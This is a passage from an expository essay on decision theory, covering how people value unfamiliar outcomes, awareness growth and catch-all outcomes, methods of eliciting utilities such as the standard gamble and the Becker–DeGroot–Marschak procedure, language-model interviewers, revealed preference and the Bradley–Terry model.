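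The number of lunches matters to the pessimist when the known fruit is worth 0.4. Eating it three times is worth 1.2, while the best plan that starts with a new fruit is worth at least 1.323. As with the banana, the extra value comes from information she can use at later lunches.

If the 0.7 fruit is always on offer, the pessimist will never try anything new, however many lunches she has left. She allows that a new fruit may beat all the others, but she then assumes it will be worth exactly 0.7. The optimist would start exploring if she had at least five lunches. People's choices also depend on whether they are trying something or committing to it. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Commitment issues*, people usually pick an unfamiliar item when they want to learn about something, but prefer a familiar one when deciding what to acquire.

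### Choosing what to compare it with

Exchangeability is a strong assumption to make about someone who is assumed to know almost nothing. The fruits she has eaten are probably not a random sample, since shops stock fruits that people tend to like. A fruit that nobody sells may be worse than her experience suggests, and one recommended by a friend with similar tastes may be better.

She may also know what kind of fruit it is. Suppose the fruits worth 0.5 and 0.7 are green and red grapes, and the new fruit is a yellow grape. She could apply the method to grapes alone, since they are more relevant than the other fruits, but with only two known utilities the bounds are 0.4 and 0.733, a range twice as wide as before.

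A hierarchical model avoids choosing between the two groups. It arranges foods in a tree, with grapes as a branch of fruit and fruit as a branch of food, and estimates both the typical taste of each branch and how much the items on it vary. If grapes of different colours have always tasted alike, a yellow grape will probably taste like the others, and two examples may be enough for a confident estimate. The model has less evidence about a durian, an Asian fruit that people describe as unlike anything else. It would have to place the durian on a new branch and rely on what is known about fruit or food in general. The same model can add a bonus or a penalty for novelty. A penalty can represent someone who dislikes trying new things, but it makes novelty part of the outcome's value, which Collins wanted to avoid when explaining neophobia.

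The limits of the scale are a more serious problem, which Houlding and Coolen acknowledge. One-sixth of the probability lies above the best fruit so far, so the upper bound for a new fruit depends on the top of the scale. If a wonderful fruit could be worth 3, the upper bound would rise from 0.542 to 0.875, and an optimist would choose the new fruit over the 0.7 fruit even for a single lunch. If a poisonous one could be worth −3, the lower bound would fall from 0.375 to −0.125. Five ordinary fruits provide no evidence about either limit. This may not matter much for fruit, because people have a fair idea of how good or bad a lunch can be. But Paul claimed that people don't know how good or bad parenthood can be, so the method gives them a range only if they assume that they do know.

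### Keeping options open

Sometimes a person doesn't have to value an unfamiliar outcome now, because she can postpone the choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank menus, which are sets of options from which they will choose later. Suppose a woman is booking a dinner several months away and must choose between a restaurant that serves only steak, one that serves only fish, and one that serves both. If she knew which dish she would want, the third restaurant would be no better than the one that served only that dish. If she strictly prefers the third to each of the others, she must think she might want either dish.

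Kreps proved that, under mild conditions, someone who never minds having extra options ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes. The value of a menu x is

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

where s is a possible future taste, b is an item on the menu and U(b, s) is the utility of that item given that taste. She imagines choosing the best item under each taste and adds up the results. If steak is worth 3 and fish 1 when she is hungry, but steak is worth 0 and fish 2 when she isn't, each single-dish restaurant has a value of 3. The one with both has a value of 3 + 2 = 5.

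The formula resembles the one in adaptive utility, but a theorist using adaptive utility begins with the candidate utility functions. Kreps began with choices between menus and derived the future tastes from them, much as Savage derived probabilities from bets. This makes the theory attractive when a person can't say what might happen. For example, a captain may pay for a ship with both sails and oars without being able to describe the circumstances in which she would need the oars. Economists call such circumstances unforeseen contingencies, and Kreps later proposed his theory as a model of them.

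The difficulty is that very different lists of tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one and is indifferent between menus of equal length. With three dishes, both of these lists fit her choices:

| | List A: steak, fish, pasta | List B: steak, fish, pasta |
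|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Future 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Future 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 on list A, and 6, 8 and 9 on list B. Both lists therefore rank larger menus higher. But they have no future taste in common, because every taste on list A leaves her indifferent between two of the dishes and no taste on list B does.

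Dekel and colleagues solved this by putting lotteries on the menus. Take a menu with two items, which are steak and a coin toss between fish and pasta. Would she value a third item, a coin toss between steak and fish? If list A is right, she wouldn't, because one of the first two items is always at least as good. If list B is right, she would, because in future 2 the new toss is worth 2.5 and each of the other items is worth 2. With enough choices of this kind, only one list of future tastes remains, provided that each future taste follows expected utility. The theory also allows for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu, such as a dieter who wants to avoid temptation. (In a later correction, written with Todd Sarver, Dekel and colleagues strengthened the conditions for two of their three versions of the theorem.)

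Even a unique list doesn't show how likely each taste is. Doubling the probability of a future and halving all the utilities in it leaves the value of every menu unchanged, just as the traveller's bets on a horse race couldn't separate her probability for Red from how much the cities mattered to her if Red won. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) tries to separate probabilities from utilities by letting the choice of menu depend on information the person receives.

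It is also debatable whether this is a theory of the unforeseen. Someone who can list every way she might come to feel about her options has arguably foreseen everything that matters to her, even if she can't say what would cause those feelings. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the agent has such a list in mind or only chooses as if she did. In either case, she already knows the items on the menu. They can include the captain's oars, which are familiar objects whose future usefulness is uncertain, but not an unknown continent.

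### "None of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome defined only as none of the outcomes the agent can describe. She may not know what it is, or whether it exists, but she can still think it more or less likely and hope for it or fear it. In their example, a captain sailing from Spain to India can take the familiar route around Africa or an untried route west. She can describe two outcomes, reaching India and sinking. Adding "neither" gives three possible results for each route, and so nine combinations across the two routes, of which she can fully describe only four.

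Karni and Vierø find the utility of "neither" using bets that pay whatever is discovered. These bets pay it only in cases where there is a discovery, because nobody can promise to deliver an undescribed outcome if none turns up. Suppose reaching India has utility 1 and sinking has utility 0. If the captain is indifferent between the unforeseen outcome, whatever it is, and a lottery with a 40% chance of India and a 60% chance of sinking, in the cases where there is such an outcome, its utility is 0.4. This method gives a single number only if her answer does not depend on what she would receive in the cases she can describe. Karni and Vierø adopt this condition as an axiom.

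She can then compare the routes. If the familiar route around Africa has a 60% chance of reaching India, it is worth 0.6. Suppose sailing west has a 50% chance of reaching India, a 20% chance of sinking and a 30% chance of ending in some way she can't describe. If the utility of the undescribed outcome is u, sailing west is worth 0.5 + 0.3u, so she should do it if u is greater than 1/3. Two captains who agree on every probability can therefore choose different routes if one is excited by the unknown and the other fears it.

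### After a discovery

Now suppose the captain learns of a new possible outcome, such as landing on an unknown continent. This is an example of awareness growth. She can't use Bayes' rule to respond, because she had no probability for that outcome. Karni and Vierø assume that the relative likelihoods of the outcomes she could already describe stay the same, a principle called reverse Bayesianism. If reaching India was two and a half times as likely as sinking, it still is, though both may now be less likely. She might give the continent 55%, India 25%, sinking 10% and anything still undescribed 10%.

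A discovery can raise or lower the probability of further surprises. When explorers mapped another region of the Earth, there was less left to find. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but opened up many others, so biologists could reasonably have come to expect more surprises.

Reverse Bayesianism is not plausible in every case. A captain might think she has a 50% chance of reaching India and a 20% chance of sinking. If she then realizes there is an even chance that a continent blocks her route, her probability of reaching India should fall to about 25%, but her probability of sinking may stay near 20% because the ship could still sink on the way to the continent. The ratio between the two probabilities changes because the possible continent affects her chance of reaching India more than her chance of sinking. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, also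 argue that the principle has counterexamples, and that awareness growth can have radical and unpredictable effects on a person's beliefs.

A separate body of work concerns how likely a surprise is. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, discusses a rule from the statistics of discovering new species. If someone has made T observations and k of them were of something new at the time, the chance that the next one will be new is

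(α × k + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much past novelties make her expect more. After ten voyages with four kinds of ending, the chance of a fifth kind is 1/11, or about 9%, if θ is 1 and α is 0. If α is 0.5 instead, the chance is 3/11, or about 27%. The special case where θ is 1 and α is 0 goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. The rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, and the captain can use it to base the probability of "neither" on her records. But she still has to choose θ and α, and the rule doesn't determine how good or bad a new ending would be.

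### Can a catch-all have a justified value?

Philosophers call an outcome such as "neither" a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson use the term more narrowly than some others do, for a broad class of possibilities that a person suspects exist and thinks she may later be able to describe, rather than for everything she is unaware of. They point out that people reason about vaguely described outcomes all the time. Someone choosing between cycling and driving to work can consider "some unusual road incident" without asking whether it would be a collision or an attack by magpies. People also go to film festivals partly hoping to discover kinds of film they have never heard of, and they can weigh that possibility against staying at home.

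Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on anything like the necessary scale, and most of its possible side effects are unknown. A policymaker might prefer it in every case she can describe and still decide against it. If her preferences follow expected utility, her decision implies that she expects it to do worse in the catch-all, which covers the cases she can't describe. Suppose she gives the cases she can describe a probability of 90%, and geoengineering is better by 2 units of utility in all of them. Her refusal then implies that she expects it to be worse by more than 18 units in the catch-all. If she had given the catch-all only 1%, the figure would be 198.

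This inference works only if the policymaker can describe some cases completely, so that she has a standard of comparison. If she can describe "severe smog with no other effects", her preferences can reveal how she values "severe smog with other effects". If she suspects that every case on her list contains some important difference she can't identify, she has no such standard.

It also infers the value from her decision. That is useful to an observer, but the policymaker wants to know whether she ought to refuse, and a figure of −18 inferred from her refusal can't justify refusing. The captain's 0.4 has the same weakness, because it reflects how she feels about the unknown, and she may have no reason to feel that way.

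Steele and Stefánsson's principle of awareness reflection requires a person's present attitudes to match, on average, the attitudes she expects to have once she is aware of more. If the captain thinks she will probably look back on any unforeseen ending as a disaster, she can't consistently give it a high value now. This extends the idea that someone learning about her own tastes should already value bananas at the average of her possible later estimates. But the principle only requires present and expected values to agree, and doesn't determine what they should be. The captain can value the surprise at 0.1 or at 0.9 and satisfy the principle, as long as she expects to judge it the same way later.

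*Unawareness as a computational constraint*, an essay replying to the writer DiGiovanni, makes a related argument for using precise values. It treats unawareness as a limit on how much a person can compute, and assumes that a rational person can't predict which way further reflection will move her estimate. On this view, her current estimate is the best available guide to what an ideal version of herself would conclude. This gives her a reason not to revise the estimate without new thought or evidence, but it doesn't show where the estimate should have started, since both captains could say that they expect no change on average.

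To choose between 0.1 and 0.9, the captain needs evidence about surprises. Suppose she knows of four earlier voyages that ended in ways nobody had foreseen, and she values those endings at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. If the next surprise is exchangeable with them, Houlding and Coolen's method puts its expected utility between 0.28 and 0.48, which excludes both captains' figures. But she needs to know whether u is greater than 1/3, and the range includes values above and below that.

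The evidence also has the same defects as before, and they are worse here. Crews who met the worst surprises may not have returned to report them. The calculation also assumes that no surprise could be worse than sinking or better than reaching India, but finding a continent might be worth far more than a cargo of spices. If the best possible surprise were worth 3, the upper bound would rise from 0.48 to 0.88. A regular visitor to film festivals is in a much better position. She has had many similar surprises and knows roughly how good or bad an evening can be, so she can give her catch-all a value that isn't arbitrary. Geoengineering has no close precedents and no agreed limit on the harm, so any single number would be largely a guess, and a wide range is easier to defend.

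A wide range doesn't always prevent a decision. If the captain could turn back on meeting anything unexpected, and returning home safely were worth 0.4 to her, then no unforeseen outcome would be worth less than 0.4, as long as she noticed the danger in time. Sailing west would then be worth at least 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. This is more than the 0.6 for the familiar route, so she could choose to sail west without knowing what the unforeseen outcomes were worth.

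## Eliciting utilities by asking questions

The captain in the last section put a value on an unforeseen outcome by saying which gamble she would accept in its place. In elicitation, analysts ask similar questions to find out how people value illnesses, treatments and goods. The respondent may be a patient who needs advice, or a member of the public whose answers will guide health policy. Respondents usually give a number even if they have never thought about the outcome before.

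### Gambles, money and years of life

The standard gamble measures a person's utilities by asking her to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, the comparison used in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the usual wording. The respondent imagines living with some condition. A new pill would cure it with probability p and otherwise cause a painless death. Suppose she would take the pill if p were 95% but not if it were 60%. The analyst tries other values until she is indifferent between taking the pill and living with the condition, perhaps at 80%. Health research usually gives full health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, so the condition's utility is then 0.8.

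The analyst can halve the remaining range each time, alternate between high and low values, or start high and come down in small steps. The final answer depends partly on which method the analyst uses. People also make most of their mistakes near the point of indifference, which is what the analyst is trying to find.

The analyst finds a certainty equivalent by keeping the gamble fixed and varying the certain outcome. In an example from the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, the gamble is an even chance of $200,000 or nothing. Many people would be equally happy with about $40,000 for certain. If $200,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, then $40,000 has a utility of 0.5. The analyst can next offer an even chance of $40,000 or nothing. If the respondent would be equally happy with $15,000 for certain, that sum has a utility of 0.25. The analyst can build a whole curve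 with a few more questions.

The time trade-off, which researchers used in the colostomy studies, involves no gamble. If a respondent considers eight healthy years as good as ten years with a condition, the utility of the condition is 8/10, or 0.8. This calculation assumes that every year of life is worth the same to her. If the value of a lifespan is proportional to the square root of its length, the same answer implies a utility of √0.8, or about 0.89.

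Each method assumes the respondent already knows a good deal. The standard gamble requires her to know what the condition would be like and how she feels about various risks of death. A certainty equivalent requires her to know what large sums would do for her, and the time trade-off requires her to know how she would feel after years of illness, something patients and the public judge differently. Her answers also don't show how unsure she is, because someone unsure what a condition would be worth to her should answer as if she were certain it was worth the average of the values she considers possible.

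### Naming a price

When people are asked what they would pay for something, they may understate the figure in the hope of a bargain. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised a procedure that removes this incentive. The respondent states the most she would pay, and then a random draw sets the price. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the item at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

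Suppose a mug is worth $6 to her, and the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If she says $8 and the price turns out to be $7, she has to pay $7 for a $6 mug. If she says $4 and the price is $5, she misses a gain of $1. Her figure determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she can't gain by misstating it, whatever the price turns out to be. Her average gain from stating a price of b is (6b − b²/2)/10:

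| Price she states | Average gain |
|---|---|
| $4 | $1.60 |
| $5 | $1.75 |
| $6 | $1.80 |
| $7 | $1.75 |
| $8 | $1.60 |

Answering honestly is the respondent's best strategy, but an error of $1 costs her only five cents on average, so she has little reason to think hard.

The procedure gives her a reason to report her value but doesn't help her find out what it is. If she thinks an unfamiliar gadget has a 70% chance of being worth $8 to her and a 30% chance of being worth nothing, and she doesn't mind small risks, she should say $5.60. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) points out that if learning about a product takes too much effort, the procedure may not show how much informed people would value it.

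### Different questions, different answers

If people judged gambles by expected utility, a condition would have the same utility whichever question the analyst asked. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 65 economics students in Spain, who answered five kinds of question in sessions at least a week apart. One condition involved moderate pain, some anxiety, and some difficulty with walking and washing. The table is based on the median answers for 24 years with this condition, with every year counted as equally valuable.

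| Question (the student supplies the missing number) | Median answer | Utility | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years ill for certain, or a __ chance of 24 healthy years | 68% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| __ years ill for certain, or a 68% chance of 24 healthy years | 27 years | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 24 years ill for certain, or a 68% chance of __ healthy years | 28 years | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| a 35% chance of 24 years ill, or a __ chance of 24 healthy years | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
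| a 35% chance of 24 years ill, or a 35% chance of __ healthy years | 11 years | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In every gamble, the alternative to the years of life was immediate death. The top row is the standard gamble, and the row below it is a certainty equivalent. The 68% shown here stands for the probability each student gave in the standard gamble, so a consistent student would have answered "24 years" to both questions that use it. Questions that offered a guaranteed outcome gave higher utilities than those with a gamble on both sides. Across all the conditions and durations, the largest gap between two methods was 0.39, on a scale where death and full health are 1 apart.

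The corrected figures come from prospect theory, a description of how people actually choose under risk. According to this theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to larger ones, and they care more about losses than about equal gains. A person facing the standard gamble seems to treat the certain illness as her starting point, so the cure is a gain and death is a loss. She therefore demands a better chance of a cure than her utilities alone would justify. The corrected utility is

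w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights she gives to the chances of the gain and the loss, and λ is how many times more a loss matters to her than an equal gain. With standard estimates, a 68% chance of a cure has a weight of about 0.52, a 32% chance of death has a weight of about 0.34, and λ is 2.25. The utility falls from 0.68 to 0.52/(0.52 + 2.25 × 0.34), or about 0.40.

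Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed corrections of this kind, which removed the gap between standard gambles and certainty equivalents in their experiment. They recommended using the corrected figures whenever the analyst can't resolve the biases directly with the respondent.

The Spanish results are less encouraging. The correction brings four of the five methods close together but pushes the fifth up to 0.70. Across two conditions and three durations, the researchers made 60 comparisons between pairs of methods. They found significant differences in 44 without correction and in 33 with the standard correction. Fitting the correction to each student reduced the number to 15, though some improvement was inevitable because the fitted version had more adjustable parameters. Bleichrodt (2001), in *Probability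 Weighting in Choice under Risk*, had already found that correcting for probability weighting widened the gap between people's answers to one-stage and two-stage gambles that were equivalent in theory. An average correction is therefore a doubtful guide to any one patient's utilities, especially since people vary widely in how they treat probabilities and losses.

### Misunderstood rules and reversed preferences

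With most goods, nobody can check whether a stated price is correct. Cason and Plott (2012) avoided this problem in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* by giving people a card that they could exchange for $2. Each person named a selling price, and a random offer was drawn between $0 and $8. If the offer was higher than the named price, the person sold the card for the amount of the offer. The correct price to name was $2, but only about 17% of people came within five cents of it. Cason and Plott concluded that some people had confused the procedure with an auction in which sellers receive the price they ask, which would make it sensible to ask for more than $2.

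Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the result but found that this particular confusion couldn't explain what people did in closely related tasks. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, ran a larger test online with 2,575 people and cards worth $1 or $3. They explained the rules with examples, checked that people understood them, and removed inattentive participants, but only 15.5% of the stated prices were exactly right. People did no better when they were certain to be paid than when the payments were imaginary. An auction against three other people, in which stating one's true value is also the best strategy, raised the share of exact answers to 20%.

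The range of possible offers also affects the answers, though in theory it shouldn't. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with an item worth $3. The average asking price was about $2.68 when offers went up to $4, $3.41 when they went up to $6, and $5.45 when the range was wider still. *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism* (Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher, 2013) found that the prices people state for ordinary goods also depend on the offers they see.

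A more famous inconsistency is the preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, but ask a higher price for the second gamble than for the first. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried hard to eliminate the effect but failed. If people prefer more money to less and each price is worth exactly as much to them as the gamble, their preferences are circular. But several economists found another explanation. A procedure that sets the price at random turns the sale of a gamble into a larger gamble. A person who violates the independence condition may value the original gamble differently when it is part of the larger one, so her stated price may differ from what the gamble alone is worth to her.

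### Are preferences found or constructed?

Many psychologists concluded from preference reversals that people often have no settled value for a question to uncover, so they construct one while answering. That value depends on what the question makes prominent. For example, naming a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing between gambles may make them think about the chance of winning. If this is right, there may be no true utility for a correction to recover.

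The card experiments are a good reason not to infer this from unstable answers alone. Everyone knew the card was worth a fixed sum and presumably preferred more money to less, yet their answers still changed with the range of offers. People can have a settled preference and report it badly. Rankings also seem more stable than numbers. In the Spanish study, every student included in the analysis valued the milder condition above the more severe one, even though the utilities depended so much on the method.

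But misunderstanding the rules doesn't fully explain why people often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* defends this finding against Cason and Plott. According to the economist Peter Wakker's *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts*, he and his colleagues also found the effect using Prince, a method they designed to make people's incentives clearer.

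Other economists reply that people discover their preferences through practice. The economist John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports memorabilia showed little or no endowment effect. But traders make similar deals repeatedly and soon learn whether they did well, whereas people can't practise having a first child or choosing a treatment for a fatal disease. Practice also doesn't always help, since people kept choosing the longer unpleasant noise through ten choices. It seems likely that people have fairly settled values for familiar goods and construct many of their other values. This is a problem for elicitation, because analysts need it most when the outcome is unfamiliar.

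### Asking only what the decision requires

Finding a precise utility for every outcome can take hours, but most decisions don't require it. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* notes that an adviser can ignore outcomes that can't occur, and can stop asking questions when another answer wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify the effort of getting it.

Chajewska and colleagues built this idea into a procedure for women considering prenatal tests. Some of these tests can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it estimates from women who have already gone through a full interview. (The averaging requires a common scale, so all the functions share the same best and worst outcomes.) It then repeats four steps:

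1. Find the plan that is best on average, given the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much utility the woman would lose, on average, by following this plan instead of the one that is best for her. Stop if the loss is small enough.
3. Otherwise, ask the standard-gamble question whose answer would most improve the decision.
4. Update the distribution and start again.

Suppose a patient can have surgery, with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death, or take a drug that is equally likely to cure her or leave her with chronic pain. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, surgery has an expected utility of 0.85. If life with the pain has a utility of u, the drug has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.5u, which is higher than 0.85 if u is above 0.7. Earlier patients' answers suggest that u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Its average is 0.75,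 so the drug has an expected utility of 0.875 and is the better choice for now.

The adviser could ask whether she would accept a pill with a 70% chance of curing the pain and a 30% chance of killing her. There is a 40% chance that she would, in which case u is below 0.7 and she should have surgery, worth 0.85. Otherwise u averages 0.85 and the drug is worth 0.925. Asking the question therefore raises the average value of the decision by 0.02, to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.925 = 0.895. Asking about a 90% chance of a cure instead would be useless, because the drug would look even better than before if she refused that pill, and as good as surgery if she accepted it. The adviser can stop after the 70% question without knowing her exact utility.

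As in this example, the most useful question about an outcome is always about a value at which two plans are equally good. The program needs to consider only those values, which makes it fast.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, using a model with 108 outcomes. On average, it needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations lost between 0.01 and 0.04 of utility. With a stricter stopping rule, it needed between 5.9 and 9.0 questions and lost at most 0.015 on average. Some recommendations lost much more, including one that lost 0.28 under the looser rule. The program looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that would be useful together.

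If there are no earlier patients to learn from, the adviser can use minimax regret. This approach uses only the limits that the person's answers place on their utilities, without assuming which values within those limits are likely. The regret of an option is how much worse it is than the best alternative. For each option, the adviser finds the largest regret that the limits allow, then recommends the option for which this is smallest. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues apply the method to products with many possible configurations in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, and Wang and Boutilier compare ways of choosing standard-gamble questions to reduce the largest regret quickly.

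Suppose the adviser knows only that u is between 0.5 and 1. The drug compares worst with surgery if u is 0.5, when it is worth 0.75, or 0.10 less than surgery. Surgery compares worst with the drug if u is 1, when it is worth 0.15 less. The adviser recommends the drug because its largest regret, 0.10, is smaller. If the patient then says that she would refuse a pill with a 60% chance of a cure, u is at least 0.6 and the drug's largest regret falls to 0.05. An adviser who can accept a loss of that size can stop asking questions.

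The two methods can disagree. If u averaged 0.6 in records of similar patients, the drug would be worth 0.8 on average and Chajewska's program would favour surgery, while minimax regret would still favour the drug. It seems better to use such records when they are good, since otherwise an unlikely value of u can determine the decision. Minimax regret is also odd in that adding a third option can reverse its ranking of the first two, according to the University of Toronto notes.

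Both methods, as described here, assume that the patient's answers reflect her true utilities. If her utility for the pain is 0.5 but her fear of loss makes her refuse the pill with a 70% chance of a cure, both will recommend the drug when surgery would be better for her. Chajewska and colleagues' questions were usually far from the point of indifference, which should reduce careless mistakes. But the Spanish students' standard-gamble answer fell from 0.68 to 0.40 after correction, and a bias that large could change a recommendation even when the question seems easy.

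### Language models as interviewers

Language models can ask open questions and follow up on the answers, which might help people who find gambles confusing. *TO-GATE* (2025) trained a model to ask clarifying questions and summarise the replies, and improved on earlier systems in standard tests. But the users in those tests were other language models, whose instructions largely settled their preferences beforehand, so the tests provide little evidence about people who are still working out what they want.

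Tests with human participants have had mixed results. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) describes a system in which one model interviews a person about their taste in images while another analyses the replies and suggests what to explore next. The system assessed images according to that person's taste better than humans did.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten broad questions about their lives, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers. The participants also answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money or which of two obligations to put first. A second model, GPT-5, then tried to predict those answers.

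| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview made no reliable difference. Among the 26 people who had also answered four fixed follow-up questions, predictions based on the tailored questions were about as accurate (40.2%) as those based on the fixed ones (39.4%). Su and colleagues had a newer model check the transcripts, and for 85% of the errors it found nothing that would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. A better predictor would therefore probably not have helped much. The interviews did raise the success rate for predicting people's self-reported personality types from 33% to 54%, but they didn't reveal how people would trade one value against another. Su and colleagues also cite a 2025 study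 in which interviews by language models did not significantly improve the elicitation of moral preferences.

More direct questions seem to work better. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* describes a program that asked people to compare options for allocating donor hearts and fitted a utility function to each person's answers. On ten further comparisons, these functions predicted 75.8% of the answers on average, and they were more accurate when one option was clearly better. The 75.8% isn't directly comparable with the 40%, because many of the dilemmas offered more possible answers. But the program asked people about the same trade-offs that appeared in the later comparisons, whereas the hour-long interviews mostly didn't cover the trade-offs in the dilemmas.

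## Learning utilities from choices and ratings

Purchases and ratings, like interviews and experiments, are evidence of what people want. Shops record what their customers buy, and chatbots ask users to rate their answers. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s, and AI developers now train language models on human ratings. Such evidence is plentiful, but people often choose or rate something before they know how it will turn out.

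### Which choices fit a utility function

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy, an approach known as revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of fruit when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Suppose she buys these baskets in two different weeks:

| | Prices | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
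|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | apples $1, bananas $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | apples $2, bananas $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $10 | $8 |

In each week, she could have bought the other basket and had $2 left for more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, her first choice implies that she prefers the first basket and her second choice implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices.

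In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if the revealed preferences never contradict each other in this way, even through a long chain of purchases. To test this, an economist looks for a utility uᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of basket i − cost of basket j)

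with both costs at the prices of purchase j. For the table, the bracket is −2 in both directions, so each basket would need a lower utility than the other. If the shopper had swapped the two baskets, the bracket would be +2 in both directions. Many utilities would then satisfy the condition, and they would not even agree on which basket is better.

The test also assumes that her tastes stayed the same. A shopper who discovered between the two weeks that she loved apples would fail it, although both of her choices were sensible.

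### Choices based on mistakes

What people choose depends on what they believe as well as what they want. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, calls this the argument from belief, and it is one of the two most common objections to treating preferences as mere patterns of choice. Suppose a man walks across town to a noodle shop that has closed down. His walk shows a liking for noodles only if he thought the shop was open. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Like Dietrich and List, he thought that economists could refer to states of mind.

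An observer can still learn about someone's preferences from their mistakes, given a theory of those mistakes. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a man who bets on coin tosses. After six heads in a row, he chooses to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he chooses the reverse. If he believes that a run is likely to end, he thinks each bet will probably get him blueberries, so he must prefer them. If he just likes to bet on a change, the observer can learn nothing about his taste in berries from these choices.

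*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together from its choices. The program calculates how likely each of many possible agents would be to make the observed choices, then updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. One of the biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of an outcome falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. If a delay of d days divides an outcome's value by 1 + d, someone will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

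In one test, an agent on a simple map ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without this bias inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The program assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café, because it might have set out for the café and given in to temptation on the way. In another test, the agent took a long route to the café, perhaps to avoid the doughnut shop or because it was heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar walks, they also found temptation the most plausible explanation.

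These inferences depend on which mistakes the program allows for. A smoker who wishes she could quit may buy as many cigarettes as one who is happy to smoke. To tell them apart, an observer needs an assumption about temptation or other evidence, such as what each says.

### A scale from inconsistent choices

Afriat's condition leaves no room for error, but people often choose differently when they face the same options twice. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses these inconsistencies to measure utility. The probability that a person chooses A over B is

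P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If the two utilities are equal, she chooses each option half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, she chooses A about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. An observer can also infer differences in utility from how often she chooses each option. If she chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, then A's utility must be 2 higher than C's. The model therefore predicts that she will choose A over C 88% of the time, which the observer can check.

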